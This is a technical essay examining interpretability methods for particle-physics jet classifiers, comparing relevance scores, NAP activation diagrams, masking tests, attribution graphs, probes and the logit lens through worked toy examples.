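An input's relevance is then the sum of two parts, one due to its average value and one due to its deviation from that average on this jet. For the jet momentum in MB8S, the average is around 0.6 and no jet differs from it by much more than 10%, so at a given sensitivity nearly all of the relevance comes from the average. For TopoDNN, Khot and colleagues plotted the average parts separately and found they closely resembled the full relevances. To rank inputs, they use the mean absolute value of δrₖ over many jets, which they call MAD relevance. They considered the resulting ranking for MB8S more plausible. Many of TopoDNN's angles also ranked highly by MAD relevance, as they did by masking and SHAP.

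The toy network shows how much the change of baseline matters. Averaged over all four inputs, the activations are 2, 2 and 5, and y is 0. At (2, 1) the relevances split as follows:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Part due to the average | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Differential relevance | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The relevance of h₂ changes sign. Under plain relevance, h₂ is evidence against class A because it lowers y compared with an activation of zero. Under differential relevance, it is evidence for class A because its activation of 1 is lower than usual, and h₂ is normally higher on class B. h₁ has the largest plain relevance of the three, but its differential relevance is zero because its activation equals its average.

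Khot and colleagues state that the split holds when the inputs are only loosely correlated. The derivation also requires that changing one input leaves the relevances of the others unchanged. This can fail even for a single node, such as f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with an input of (2, 1) and an average of 3 for x₂. The output is 1, with relevances of 2 and −1. Replacing x₂ with 3 turns the node off, and both relevances become 0. δr₂ is 1 if it is the actual change in the output and 2 if it is the first-order estimate, and adding either to r(x̄₂) = 0 does not give the original relevance of −1. This failure does not depend on whether x₁ and x₂ are correlated in the data. Weak correlation does help in another way, because replacing one value with its average then produces an input more like those the network was trained on.

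MAD relevance also measures only how far an input moves the output, regardless of whether the movement helps. Its top inputs for top jets in MB8S include two shape variables that are almost perfectly correlated with two others. Khot and colleagues attribute their importance to that correlation, and cite a network retrained with only one of the three families of shape variables, which they describe as performing almost identically. In their table, however, the AUC fell from 0.980 to 0.976 and the background rejection fell by about a third, from 796 to 516. The retrained network lacked many variables, so the drop doesn't show that the two in question were useful, but it does show that the discarded families carried useful information.

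The diagnosis applies more strongly to the NAP diagram than to LRP, because an RNA score consists entirely of average behaviour, while relevance also includes deviations from it.

In the balanced version of h₃ from the previous section, the node has an outgoing weight of 5, and an output bias of −25 cancels its contribution. At (2, 1) the nodes contribute 4, −2 and 25. If the rule gives the bias its own share of the relevance, the nodes' relevances equal these contributions. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, the relevances are 0.30, −0.15 and 1.85. Either way h₃ ranks first, so plain relevance is no better than activity at showing that the bias cancels this node. Differential relevance gives h₃ zero in both cases.

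### Three tests of the same input

Duarte and colleagues report that in the Interaction Network, a network for detecting Higgs boson decays, the inputs with the largest relevance were, with a few exceptions, also those whose masking lowered the AUC most. Relevance was generally higher for tracks in background jets, while secondary vertices mattered more for Higgs jets, as expected from the physics.

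The input track_quality labels how well the detector software reconstructed a track. Its distribution has two peaks, one of which (at zero) represents absent tracks, and is almost the same for both kinds of jet. But track_quality had high relevance, and masking it lowered the AUC considerably. The inputs sv_ptrel and sv_erel, which give a secondary vertex's transverse momentum and energy relative to the jet's, had low relevance, but masking either of them lowered the AUC a great deal.

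Duarte and colleagues then retrained the network without all three and without 14 inputs that had each changed the AUC by less than 0.01% when masked. The AUC fell from 99.02% to 99.00%. Across ten trainings of the original network with different random seeds, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, so the drop is no larger than ordinary variation between runs.

| Input | Relevance | AUC drop when masked | Needed after retraining? |
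|---|---|---|---|
| track_quality | high | large | no |
| sv_ptrel, sv_erel | low | large | no |

Duarte and colleagues attribute the result for the two vertex variables to correlation. The two are highly correlated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with sv_pt, the vertex's transverse momentum. They argue that the γ rule shifts relevance towards one member of such a group, in this case sv_pt, whose relevance was very large. The retraining result is consistent with this, since a retrained network can use the remaining variable in place of the missing ones. Masking is more disruptive because the network was trained on data in which all of them vary together.

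Their explanation of track_quality works less well. They suggest that the label adds a large amount to both of the network's outputs and that the final softmax cancels it. Softmax on two outputs depends only on their difference, so this could produce high relevance without helping the classification. But then masking the label would remove the same amount from both outputs, and the AUC would not fall.

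The masking method may account for the rest. It replaced values with zero instead of the average, and for this label zero means that the track is absent. A masked jet therefore contains tracks with ordinary momenta but the quality label of an absent track, a combination that never occurred in training. One hidden node could then produce all three results. For example, a node could compute ReLU(x + q − 1), where x is a useful measurement and q is the label, equal to 1 for every real track. For positive x, the node outputs x. At x = 0.5, q has a relevance of 1, twice that of x, if the bias takes its own share. Masking q with zero turns the node into ReLU(x − 1), which outputs zero for any x below 1. A network retrained without q needs only ReLU(x). Whether the Interaction Network contains such nodes is unknown, but masking with a typical value for real tracks would be an easy check.

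This also makes the agreement between relevance and masking elsewhere in the Interaction Network less convincing. Zero is the natural baseline for LRP as well as for masking, so it may cause the same errors in both methods.

### The one ranking of hidden nodes

The top-tagger study applies relevance to hidden nodes only at the 256 summed values between the two halves of PFN. Khot and colleagues rank these nodes by MAD relevance for top jets, by MAD relevance for background jets, and by the drop in AUC when they mask each node. The top 20 nodes in the three rankings overlap noticeably, but their order differs.

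Khot and colleagues also looked for a subset of latent nodes that would be enough for the classifier. When they kept the 95 top-ranked nodes and masked the other 161 together, the AUC fell by at most 1%, so by this standard the classifier relies on somewhat over a third of the latent nodes. They had expected a small subset to matter because the NAP diagram showed little activity in that layer, and the result broadly fits that expectation.

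This agreement is a weak test of the diagram, however, because many latent nodes are zero for every jet. Those nodes have no activity, no relevance and no effect when masked, so all three measures must agree on them. The more informative cases are nodes with a low but non-zero RNA score and nodes that are very active but nearly constant. Khot and colleagues had both RNA scores and relevance rankings for this layer but did not compare them node by node.

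### Can LRP be trusted?

Sixt and colleagues raise a more general objection to rules that pass back only positive contributions. Each backward step multiplies the layer's relevances by a table of non-negative shares, and after many such steps the result depends little on the starting point. Suppose every layer has two nodes and uses the same shares. The first node sends 70% of its relevance to the first node in the layer before and 30% to the second, while the second node sends 40% and 60%. If all the relevance starts on the first node, the split is 0.70 and 0.30 after one step, 0.61 and 0.39 after two, and 0.583 and 0.417 after three. If it all starts on the second, the split is 0.40 and 0.60, then 0.52 and 0.48, then 0.556 and 0.444. The difference in the first node's share falls from 1 to 0.027 in three steps, so the explanation soon looks much the same whichever output it is supposed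 to explain.

Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same picture. They also started with pairs of random relevances at the output and measured how closely each pair lined up in the early layers. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, reached at least 0.99 for every method they tested except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT. The positive-only rule converged almost completely even in a six-layer network, so depth was not the only cause.

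The basic rule escapes the objection because it keeps negative contributions. The γ rule equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The main experiments in *When Explanations Lie* cover only the two ends of this range, so the objection may apply to the taggers' relevance scores, to a degree that depends on γ. A simple test would be to randomise a tagger's last layers and check whether the ranking of the inputs changes.

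*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partially defends such methods by arguing that their maps represent the input information used in the decision and don't score the inputs. That may explain why the maps look sensible even when the network's weights are random. But physicists who want to rank inputs need scores, so this defence doesn't help them much.

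Other evidence favours LRP. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared explanation methods on networks that process gene activity in single cells. It ranked genes by attributed importance using one set of cells, then masked them in that order in a separate set and measured how strongly the model responded. On this test, LRP was the most faithful method for every architecture. Masking is an imperfect test, as the track_quality case shows, but using separate cells rules out a ranking that only fits the examples it came from.

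Transformers pose difficulties that the jet taggers in the published diagrams don't. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing a product's relevance among its factors. You et al. illustrate the problem with y = x₁x₂x₃, using inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which give y = 24. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the inputs' relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero changes y by 24 in both versions.

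You et al. then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values they multiply. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify texts, and removed one word at a time to see how the output changed. On SST, the correlation between relevance and these changes was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer texts of IMDB, it was 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB, so which rule looks more faithful depends partly on the test. They acknowledge that masking words may itself produce inputs unlike those the model normally receives.

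Conservation is also harder to achieve. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that it fails in some transformers if the calculation ignores the relevance of positional embeddings, the part of the input that encodes word order. In experiments on vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP retained only 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP 0.82, although AttnLRP was better at locating the object in the image. Anyone who extends relevance scores to transformer-based jet taggers would face the same choice between a clearer map and one whose scores add up to the output.

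## From node scores to a two-dimensional map

An RNA score describes one node on one evaluation set. Turning the scores into a NAP diagram requires choosing an order for the nodes, a place for each layer and a colour for each class. Each choice can lead readers to infer something that isn't in the scores.

### The drawing procedure

For a trained classifier and two sets of labelled jets, the procedure is as follows:

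1. Compute every hidden node's RNA score on the background jets alone and then on the signal jets alone, so that each class has its own denominator in each layer.
2. Put a minus sign in front of the background scores.
3. Choose an order for the nodes in each layer and use it for both classes.
4. Draw each layer as a column and set the columns side by side. A cell can show only one colour, so each node needs a cell, or half a cell, for each class.
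5. Colour the cells on a scale from −1 to 1.

Roy and Neubauer's diagram of the Interaction Network has nine columns, three for each of its fully connected networks, and a vertical axis that runs from 0 to 60. Each column shows one layer, and some layers have only 20 or 24 nodes, so the columns differ in height. The mismatch is larger in TopoDNN, whose layers shrink from 300 nodes to 6. A 300-by-4 grid has 1,200 positions for 420 nodes. The other 780 have to stay blank, because filling them with zeros would make them look like idle nodes.

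### What the conventions suggest

The minus sign only marks the background class. A cell at −0.8 means the node is 80% as active on background jets as the most active node in its layer. It doesn't mean that anything inhibits the node, or that the node is evidence for background. In the three-node network from the earlier sections, with class B as the background, h₂ pushes the output towards class B and appears as +0.2 and −0.6. The constant node h₃ has no effect on the output, but appears as +1 and −1 because it is the most active node in the layer for both classes.

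Equal depths of colour don't mean equal activation either, because the denominators are separate. Suppose a layer has two nodes. Node P outputs 10 on every signal jet and 2 on every background jet, while node Q always outputs 2.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Signal score | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Background score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Signal score, shared denominator | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Background score, shared denominator | 0.2 | 0.2 |

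P is five times as active on signal jets as on the other class, yet its two cells are equally deep in colour. Q is equally active on both classes, but its colour goes from faint to full. The last two rows fix both problems by dividing by the largest average activation in the layer for either class. This shared denominator requires averages instead of sums whenever the classes differ in size.

A node's vertical position has no meaning, because the nodes in a fully connected layer have no built-in order. Swapping two nodes along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function. Even TopoDNN's 12-node layer has 479,001,600 possible orders. Khot and colleagues sort the nodes in each layer by their score for top jets. Neither Roy and Neubauer nor Duarte and colleagues mention any sorting for the Interaction Network.

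Sorting the nodes by top-jet score makes it easier to see how many are active, but it also affects how the two classes look. The top-jet colours fade evenly along every column, while the background colours look ragged. Sorting by background score would reverse this. Sorting also puts the most active nodes of every layer at the same edge of the map, where they form a band across the whole network. Being adjacent in this band means only that the nodes have the same rank in their respective layers.

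Horizontal position is more informative, but only for some networks. TopoDNN's columns follow the order of computation. The Interaction Network runs its track-pair and track–vertex networks in parallel, so its third column does not feed the fourth. The seventh column receives 70 numbers for each track: 20 derived from the third column, 20 from the sixth, and 30 original track features that bypass the first six columns.

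### The difference map

Duarte and colleagues also drew a second heatmap with the same layout, in which a cell's colour shows the absolute difference between the node's two scores:

d = |RNA(signal) − RNA|

This map needs only one cell per node and avoids the confusing minus sign. They found that the difference was very close to zero for most nodes in every layer except the last, and concluded that the network separates the classes there. In the three-node network, the differences for h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the constant node h₃ is dark in this map but not in the NAP diagram.

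That success depends on h₃ being the most active node for both classes. For P and Q, the differences are 0 and 0.8, so the map highlights the constant node instead of the one that separates the classes. This again happens because the denominators are separate. With a shared denominator, the differences become 0.8 and 0. A dark column therefore means that the nodes have similar relative activity for the two classes, though the layer as a whole could still be far more active for one of them.

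### The same layout for relevance

The grid could show relevance instead of activity. LRP already gives every hidden node a relevance score, so the only remaining steps would be to average each node's score over the jets of a class and colour its cell by that average.

It would then be natural to divide each node's score by the layer's total instead of its largest value. Khot and colleagues already scale input relevances to add up to 1. Under a rule that conserves relevance, every layer has the same total, so colours can be compared between columns, unlike in a NAP diagram. However, wide layers look pale, because the average node's share is 1/300 in TopoDNN's first hidden layer, compared with 1/6 in its last.

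| Class A | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Share of total relevance | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A minus sign now carries information, so it can't also mark the background class, and each class needs its own panel. On class B, the three-node network's average output is −4, and dividing by that total gives shares of −0.5, 1.5 and 0. The division reverses the signs, so a positive share means that the node pushes towards class B. If the average output is close to zero, the shares become very large. Relevance can also cancel between jets, since a node with +3 on half of them and −3 on the other half averages zero. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this but gives up conservation.

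### Does the map show pathways?

A NAP diagram shows scores for individual nodes, but not the connections between them. Khot and colleagues write that the diagrams visualise the network's "information propagation pathways", although a pathway ordinarily means a chain of connected nodes. For TopoDNN, the diagram shows 420 scores per class. It omits the 31,896 weights between the hidden layers, which form about 2.2 million routes from the first hidden layer to the last.

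To see what this omission costs, take a network with one input s, which is 1 for signal jets and 0.5 for background jets. The first hidden layer has nodes A = ReLU(10s) and B = ReLU(s). The second has nodes C and D, and the output is y = C + 0D − 7.5, with a positive y meaning signal. There are two ways to wire the layers together:

- Straight: C = ReLU(1A + 0B) and D = ReLU(0A + 1B)
- Crossed: C = ReLU(0A + 10B) and D = ReLU(0.1A + 0B)

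Both wirings give the same activations for every input:

| | Signal jet | Background jet | RNA score, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| y | 2.5 | −2.5 | |

The NAP diagrams are therefore identical, with A and C bright and B and D dim. In the straight network, the signal travels from A to C, as the diagrams suggest. In the crossed network, the weight between A and C is zero and the dim node B carries the entire signal. The difference map is zero everywhere for both networks. No summary of the activations could distinguish the two networks, because their activations are the same.

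The example assumes that A and B are perfectly correlated. Real nodes rarely are, but they are often strongly correlated. Khot and colleagues found, for instance, that the 256 summed values in the middle of PFN are highly correlated with one another. When the correlation is imperfect, a record of every node's activation on every jet might show which node drives C. The RNA score doesn't keep that record because it sums over the jets.

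The map does support the weaker conclusion that if a node outputs zero on every jet, no pathway for those jets runs through it, because it passes nothing on. The output must be zero for both signal and background jets. A node that outputs zero on signal jets but is active on background jets can still influence the decision, because its output distinguishes the two classes.

Identifying a pathway takes either a number for each connection or an intervention. The simplest number is the contribution, the sending node's activation multiplied by the weight. An intervention changes a node and recomputes everything after it. On a signal jet, either one distinguishes the two wirings:

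| | Straight | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A to C | 10 | 0 |
| Contribution of B to C | 0 | 10 |
| y after setting A to 0 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| y after setting B to 0 | 2.5 | −7.5 |

A large contribution on one connection doesn't show that the route affects the output. In the crossed network, A supplies all of D's input, but D's outgoing weight is zero, so nothing from A reaches the output through D. One has to trace the contributions all the way to the output. LRP does part of this tracing, since each term in its sum is the relevance that passes along one connection. Adding the terms to get a node's relevance loses the information about individual connections, although the result still distinguishes the two wirings here because LRP uses the weights. An intervention requires less bookkeeping but tests only the route a researcher selects, as in the 2026 study that patched activations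 along chosen paths in a transformer jet tagger.

### Topographic activation maps

Other designs give meaning to a node's position or draw the connections between nodes. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) based theirs on the maps of brain activity that neuroscientists make with scalp electrodes. They average each neuron's activation over a group of inputs and subtract the average over all groups. They call the table of these differences a Neuron Activation Profile, which is another meaning of "NAP". They then place the neurons of a layer on a plane so that neurons with similar values across the groups are close together, and draw one map per group. Red means above average, blue below average and white no difference.

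Here a negative value does describe the neuron's behaviour, and each colour represents the same value in every group's map. The subtraction also removes constant activity. In the three-node network, h₁ would be +1 for class A and −1 for class B, h₂ would be the reverse, and h₃ would appear white. But rescaling a neuron still changes its colour, and the two wirings above would produce the same maps.

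Krug and colleagues tested the maps on clothing images by relabelling 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as trousers. The map for the misclassified "trousers" was very similar to the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which exposed the labelling error. This is a good use of the method, but it compares groups of inputs and does not identify routes through the network.

The layout can introduce errors. Krug and colleagues tried 11 layout methods, and the best overall was UMAP followed by a step that spreads the neurons out evenly. Without such a step, the colouring program fills the gaps between neurons by interpolation. In one t-SNE layout this enlarged the red region, giving the false impression that most neurons were highly active. Each map covers only one layer, and colours cannot be compared between layers. Krug and colleagues also state that the technique alone does not explain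 a model's decisions. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) described an earlier version for speech recognition that built the layout into training, so it could not be applied to an existing network.

Jet classifiers would benefit less from a two-dimensional map than image classifiers because they have only two classes. If the classes are equal in size, every neuron's profile is some number d for one class and −d for the other. The two maps are then exact negatives, and the layout has only one number per neuron to work with. Finer groups would help, for example separating correctly and incorrectly classified jets, as Krug and colleagues did with images.

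### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs do draw connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced them and applied them to individual prompts in an 18-layer language model. Single neurons in such models are hard to interpret, which is the main obstacle, so the method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This separately trained network imitates the blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

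Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a transcoder of this kind for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model. On each token (a word or part of a word), the transcoder activates at most 360 of its roughly 1.18 million features. The resulting graph has a node for each input token, each active feature and the score of the predicted next token, as well as error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another.

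To make those effects linear, the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. With the error nodes included, the frozen model reproduces the original's activations on the prompt exactly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that each feature's total input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The contributions to C in the example above add up in the same way, with neurons in place of features.

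Zhuo and colleagues also use the graph to measure pathways directly. For each node, they scale the absolute values of the incoming edges to add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path between two nodes and add up the results to get one node's influence on the other. In the crossed network, B would have an influence of 1 on C and A would have 0. Their replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the prediction that passes through no error node. Over 100 prompts, all of which the model had predicted correctly, the score averaged 0.617, so about 38% of the influence passed through at least one error node, which nobody can interpret.

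The exact match on one prompt also relies on the error nodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when the transcoder replaces the MLP blocks completely, the model's top prediction agrees with the original on only about 50% of prompts. The attention patterns are also frozen, so the graph can't explain how they arose. Zhuo and colleagues also cite a critique by Lange and colleagues, who claim in its title that cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to learn unfaithful circuits. One concern is that an early feature can write to every later layer with little added penalty, so a graph could show one direct step where the original model takes several.

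The size of attribution graphs is a practical problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) restricts attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory, and prunes the graph again for display. In the vision-language study, human experts derived the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce that labour by clustering features automatically. Each graph also has a narrow scope, whereas a NAP diagram covers thousands of jets at once. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image generators, a graph explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step rather than a whole image.

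| | NAP diagram | Topographic map | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit shown | hidden node | hidden node | learned feature |
| Value shown | activity relative to the busiest node | difference from the average over groups | effect of one unit on another |
| Position | arbitrary or sorted | similar units close together | layer and token |
| Connections | none | none | yes |
| Inputs covered | a whole class | a group | one prompt |

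An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Users can test it with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* by setting features to chosen values and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For a classifier like TopoDNN, the graph would be much easier to build. It needs no transcoder and no error nodes, because on any one jet the ReLU nodes are either on or off and the rest of the calculation is linear. One could keep the NAP layout and draw lines for the largest contributions, averaged over many jets. Using each contribution's deviation from its average would be better, since otherwise constant nodes would again stand out. The hidden nodes might still have no meaning that a physicist could name.

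The lines might also be uninformative. In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) tried to rank the connections between particle hits in a network for neutrino detectors, but the importance scores were almost uniform. On one event, removing the supposedly unimportant connections scored 0.960 on their scale of impact, and removing the important ones scored 0.962. They attribute this to redundancy, and found that limiting each hit to 20 connections made no significant difference to the network's performance. The connections they ranked are part of the input data, not weights, but a ranking of weights could also fail to single any out if many routes carry the same information.

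## What it means when classes activate different nodes

Class separation means that different nodes of a layer are most active for different classes. It appears in some columns of a NAP diagram, where the brightest nodes for signal jets differ from those for background jets. The papers that introduced the diagram call this disentanglement and interpret it as a sign that the network has told the classes apart by the time it reaches that layer. The comparison is visual, with no threshold. The closest thing to a quantitative measure is the difference map that Duarte and colleagues drew for the Interaction Network.

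Class separation is different from linear separability, which *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) defines as the highest accuracy that a linear classifier can reach on a layer's activations. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. It classifies each input separately and can use every node in the layer together, whereas a NAP diagram compares class averages one node at a time. Researchers usually estimate linear separability with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a single layer's activations.

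Semantic disentanglement means that separate internal values track separate, meaningful properties of the input. Khot and colleagues mention variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs. Some of these, trained on celebrity portraits, have separate dimensions for age, gender, skin tone and hairstyle. For jets, one node would track the jet's mass and another its number of particles. A layer could show either semantic disentanglement or clear class separation without the other.

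### Where the published maps separate

| Network | Layer where different nodes are most active | Hidden layers after it |
|---|---|---|
| TopoDNN | third of four | 1 |
| MB8S | layer 2 of four | 2 |
| Particle Flow Network (PFN) | third and last of F, the classifying part | 0 |
| Interaction Network | last layer of the third network | 0 |

Khot and colleagues describe the separation in TopoDNN and MB8S as almost complete at these layers, which can be roughly checked against their sparsity figures. In MB8S, 26% of the hidden nodes score at least 0.2 on background jets, 36% on top jets, and 56% on at least one of the two. About 6% therefore reach 0.2 on both (26 + 36 − 56), compared with about 9% if the two sets were unrelated. In TopoDNN the shares are 14%, 24% and 30%, so about 8% reach 0.2 on both, compared with 3% if the sets were unrelated. This calculation assumes that overall sparsity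 is the share of nodes that score below 0.2 on both classes, which fits the study's explanation that MB8S has low overall sparsity because the two classes activate different nodes.

So across the whole network, the two kinds of jet share fewer active nodes than expected by chance in MB8S, and more in TopoDNN. The TopoDNN result doesn't contradict the finding for its third layer, because 402 of the network's 420 hidden nodes are in the first two layers.

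The late separation in the other two networks partly reflects their design. PFN's first half, Φ, receives one particle at a time, and one particle is rarely enough to identify the kind of jet it came from. Much of the Interaction Network works on single pairs. But F receives the whole jet from its first layer, and its map still shows no clear separation until the third layer.

Khot and colleagues saw the early separation in TopoDNN and MB8S as a reason to try shallower versions of both. The reasoning is that the layers before the separation distinguish the classes and the layers after it are largely unnecessary. This holds only if a layer in which both classes activate the same nodes has not yet distinguished them.

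### Identical maps for classes that differ

Two examples show that this doesn't follow. Each has a layer of two nodes whose map looks exactly the same for both classes.

| How the classes differ | Activations on class A | Activations on class B | RNA scores, either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| In size | (1, 0.5) | (10, 5) | 1.0, 0.5 |
| In combination | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1.0, 1.0 |

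When the classes differ in the size of their activations, a single threshold can separate them. Any input that gives the first node an activation above 5 belongs to class B. The classes are perfectly linearly separable, yet the difference map is zero for both nodes because dividing each class's activations by a separate denominator removes the tenfold difference between them. A shared denominator would preserve that difference.

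A shared denominator doesn't help when the classes differ only in which nodes are active together. If both inputs of each class are equally common, each node's average activation is 0.5 in both classes. The two nodes have a correlation of +1 within class A and −1 within class B.

A linear classifier can't sort these inputs either. Suppose that w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b were positive on both class A inputs and negative on both class B inputs. The two class A values and the two class B values each add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would then have to be both positive and negative. One more hidden layer is enough to separate the classes, because two nodes that compute ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁) have a sum of 0 on class A and 1 on class B. The original layer therefore contains all the information needed to identify the class, but neither the diagram nor a linear probe would reveal it.

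This can hardly happen in the last hidden layer of a good classifier, however. The output there (before the final sigmoid or softmax) is a weighted sum of the activations, y = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + b, so the gap between its averages on the two classes is

ȳ(A) − ȳ(B) = Σⱼ vⱼ (h̄ⱼ(A) − h̄ⱼ(B))

where a bar marks an average over one class. If every node had the same average on both classes, the output would too, and a trained classifier would be very odd if it gave top jets and background jets the same average score. Some difference in average activity is thus almost guaranteed in the last hidden layer, which makes the separation reported there for PFN and the Interaction Network much less surprising. With two outputs, the same argument applies to the difference between them.

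Classes can differ in their average activations and still have the same most active nodes. Duarte and colleagues have evidence of this from two smaller Interaction Networks, whose final representation has 16 or 8 values per track instead of 24. The classes aren't completely separated in the NAP diagrams of that layer, but the networks' AUCs were still 98.87% and 98.84%, against 99.02% for the original. After this layer, the model only sums over tracks and takes a linear combination, so a linear read-out sorts the jets very well even though the classes partly overlap in the diagrams.

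The fall in AUC is small, but larger than the usual variation between training runs. It can't be attributed to the weaker separation, because these networks also have narrower hidden layers and fewer inputs.

### PFN's latent layer

The best-studied case is PFN's latent layer, the 256 summed values between the network's two halves. The map shows very similar activity for top and background jets, so Khot and colleagues infer that PFN places both kinds of jet in the same part of the latent space. They also plotted some of the highest-ranked values individually and found no class separation. They argue that training a network only to predict the class does not particularly encourage it to separate the classes this early.

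They then computed every pairwise correlation among the 30 values whose masking lowered the AUC most, once for background jets and once for top jets. The two tables look quite different. They conclude that PFN encodes the class in correlations among its latent values, as in the example where the classes differ in combination.

Next they applied principal component analysis to the 95 latent values that they had found sufficient to keep the AUC within 1%. This method replaces correlated values with uncorrelated weighted sums, ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for. The first 37 components accounted for 99% of the variance, and plots of the leading components show a difference between the two kinds of jet.

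Some of these components correspond to familiar physical quantities. The first correlates with jet mass, at 0.82 for background jets and 0.64 for top jets, and strongly with the number of particles in the jet. The second and third correlate moderately to strongly with two of the N-subjettiness variables. In the Particle Flow Interaction Network, the tagger that Khot and colleagues built from PFN, the correlation between the first component and jet mass is close to 0.9 for both classes.

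The principal components also suggest that correlations are only part of the explanation. A principal component is a weighted sum of latent values, so if its average differs between the classes, the average of at least one latent value must differ too. The first component's average probably does differ, because the component tracks jet mass, and top and background jets have very different masses. The map would then have failed to show a difference in the average size of individual latent values, as well as a difference in how those values combine.

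PFN is especially prone to this because each latent value is a sum over particles. If one class had 1.5 times as many particles per jet and the particles were otherwise alike, all 256 sums would be 1.5 times as large on average, but the RNA scores would be identical. The number of particles does help distinguish the classes, and it correlates strongly with the first component. Redrawing the map with a shared denominator would show how much of the missing separation comes from this effect.

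### A probe and the logit lens disagree

Probes offer a more direct test of whether a layer already distinguishes the classes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the method, found that linear separability rose steadily with depth. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) likewise found higher separability in layers closer to the output. This suggests that the classes become separable gradually rather than at a single layer.

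Low separability in an early layer isn't necessarily a weakness. The study of greedy learning built image classifiers one layer at a time and trained each new layer together with a temporary classifier. With deeper temporary classifiers, linear separability rose more slowly through the early layers but ended higher.

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026), Saurabh Rai and Sanmay Ganguly probed every layer of a jet classifier, a small Particle Transformer they trained on 200,000 jets from the top-quark dataset that Khot and colleagues used. The model represents each particle as a vector of 128 numbers, and each of its four particle attention layers updates these vectors with information from the other particles. Two class attention blocks then gather the information into one extra vector, the class token. A final linear layer, the classification head, takes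 only that token as input.

At each depth, Rai and Ganguly averaged the vectors over the particles in a jet and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the jet's class. They used 7,000 jets for training and 3,000 for evaluation. They also applied the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and feeds the intermediate values into the model's own final normalisation and classification head.

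| Point in the network | Logit lens AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attention layer | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| After particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| After particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| After particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| After particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| After class block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| After class block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

According to the logit lens, the classification seems to happen in a single step in the first class block, where the AUC jumps from 0.111 to 0.973. The probe, however, reaches 0.971 after the first particle layer and then changes by only a few thousandths, which is about the size of the sampling error with 3,000 evaluation jets. Much of the class information is available even earlier, since the probe scores 0.918 before any information passes between particles.

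The logit lens AUC of 0.111 is evidence that the fourth layer contains class information. Scores with no information would give an AUC of about 0.5, and reversing the head's scores would give 0.889. As a simpler example, suppose a layer outputs (1, 2) for every top jet and (2, 1) for every background jet, and the head computes h₁ − h₂. Every top jet then scores −1 and every background jet scores +1, so the AUC is 0. A probe trained on that layer would learn to compute h₂ − h₁, with an AUC of 1.

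Rai and Ganguly therefore describe the first class block as a basis rotation, which re-expresses an existing signal in the form that the head can use. The architecture makes a mismatch between the signal and the head likely, because training fitted the head to the class token and not to the averaged particle vectors. "Rotation" is a loose description, since the block computes a new vector by attention, but the probe results support the claim that the block adds almost no linearly readable class information.

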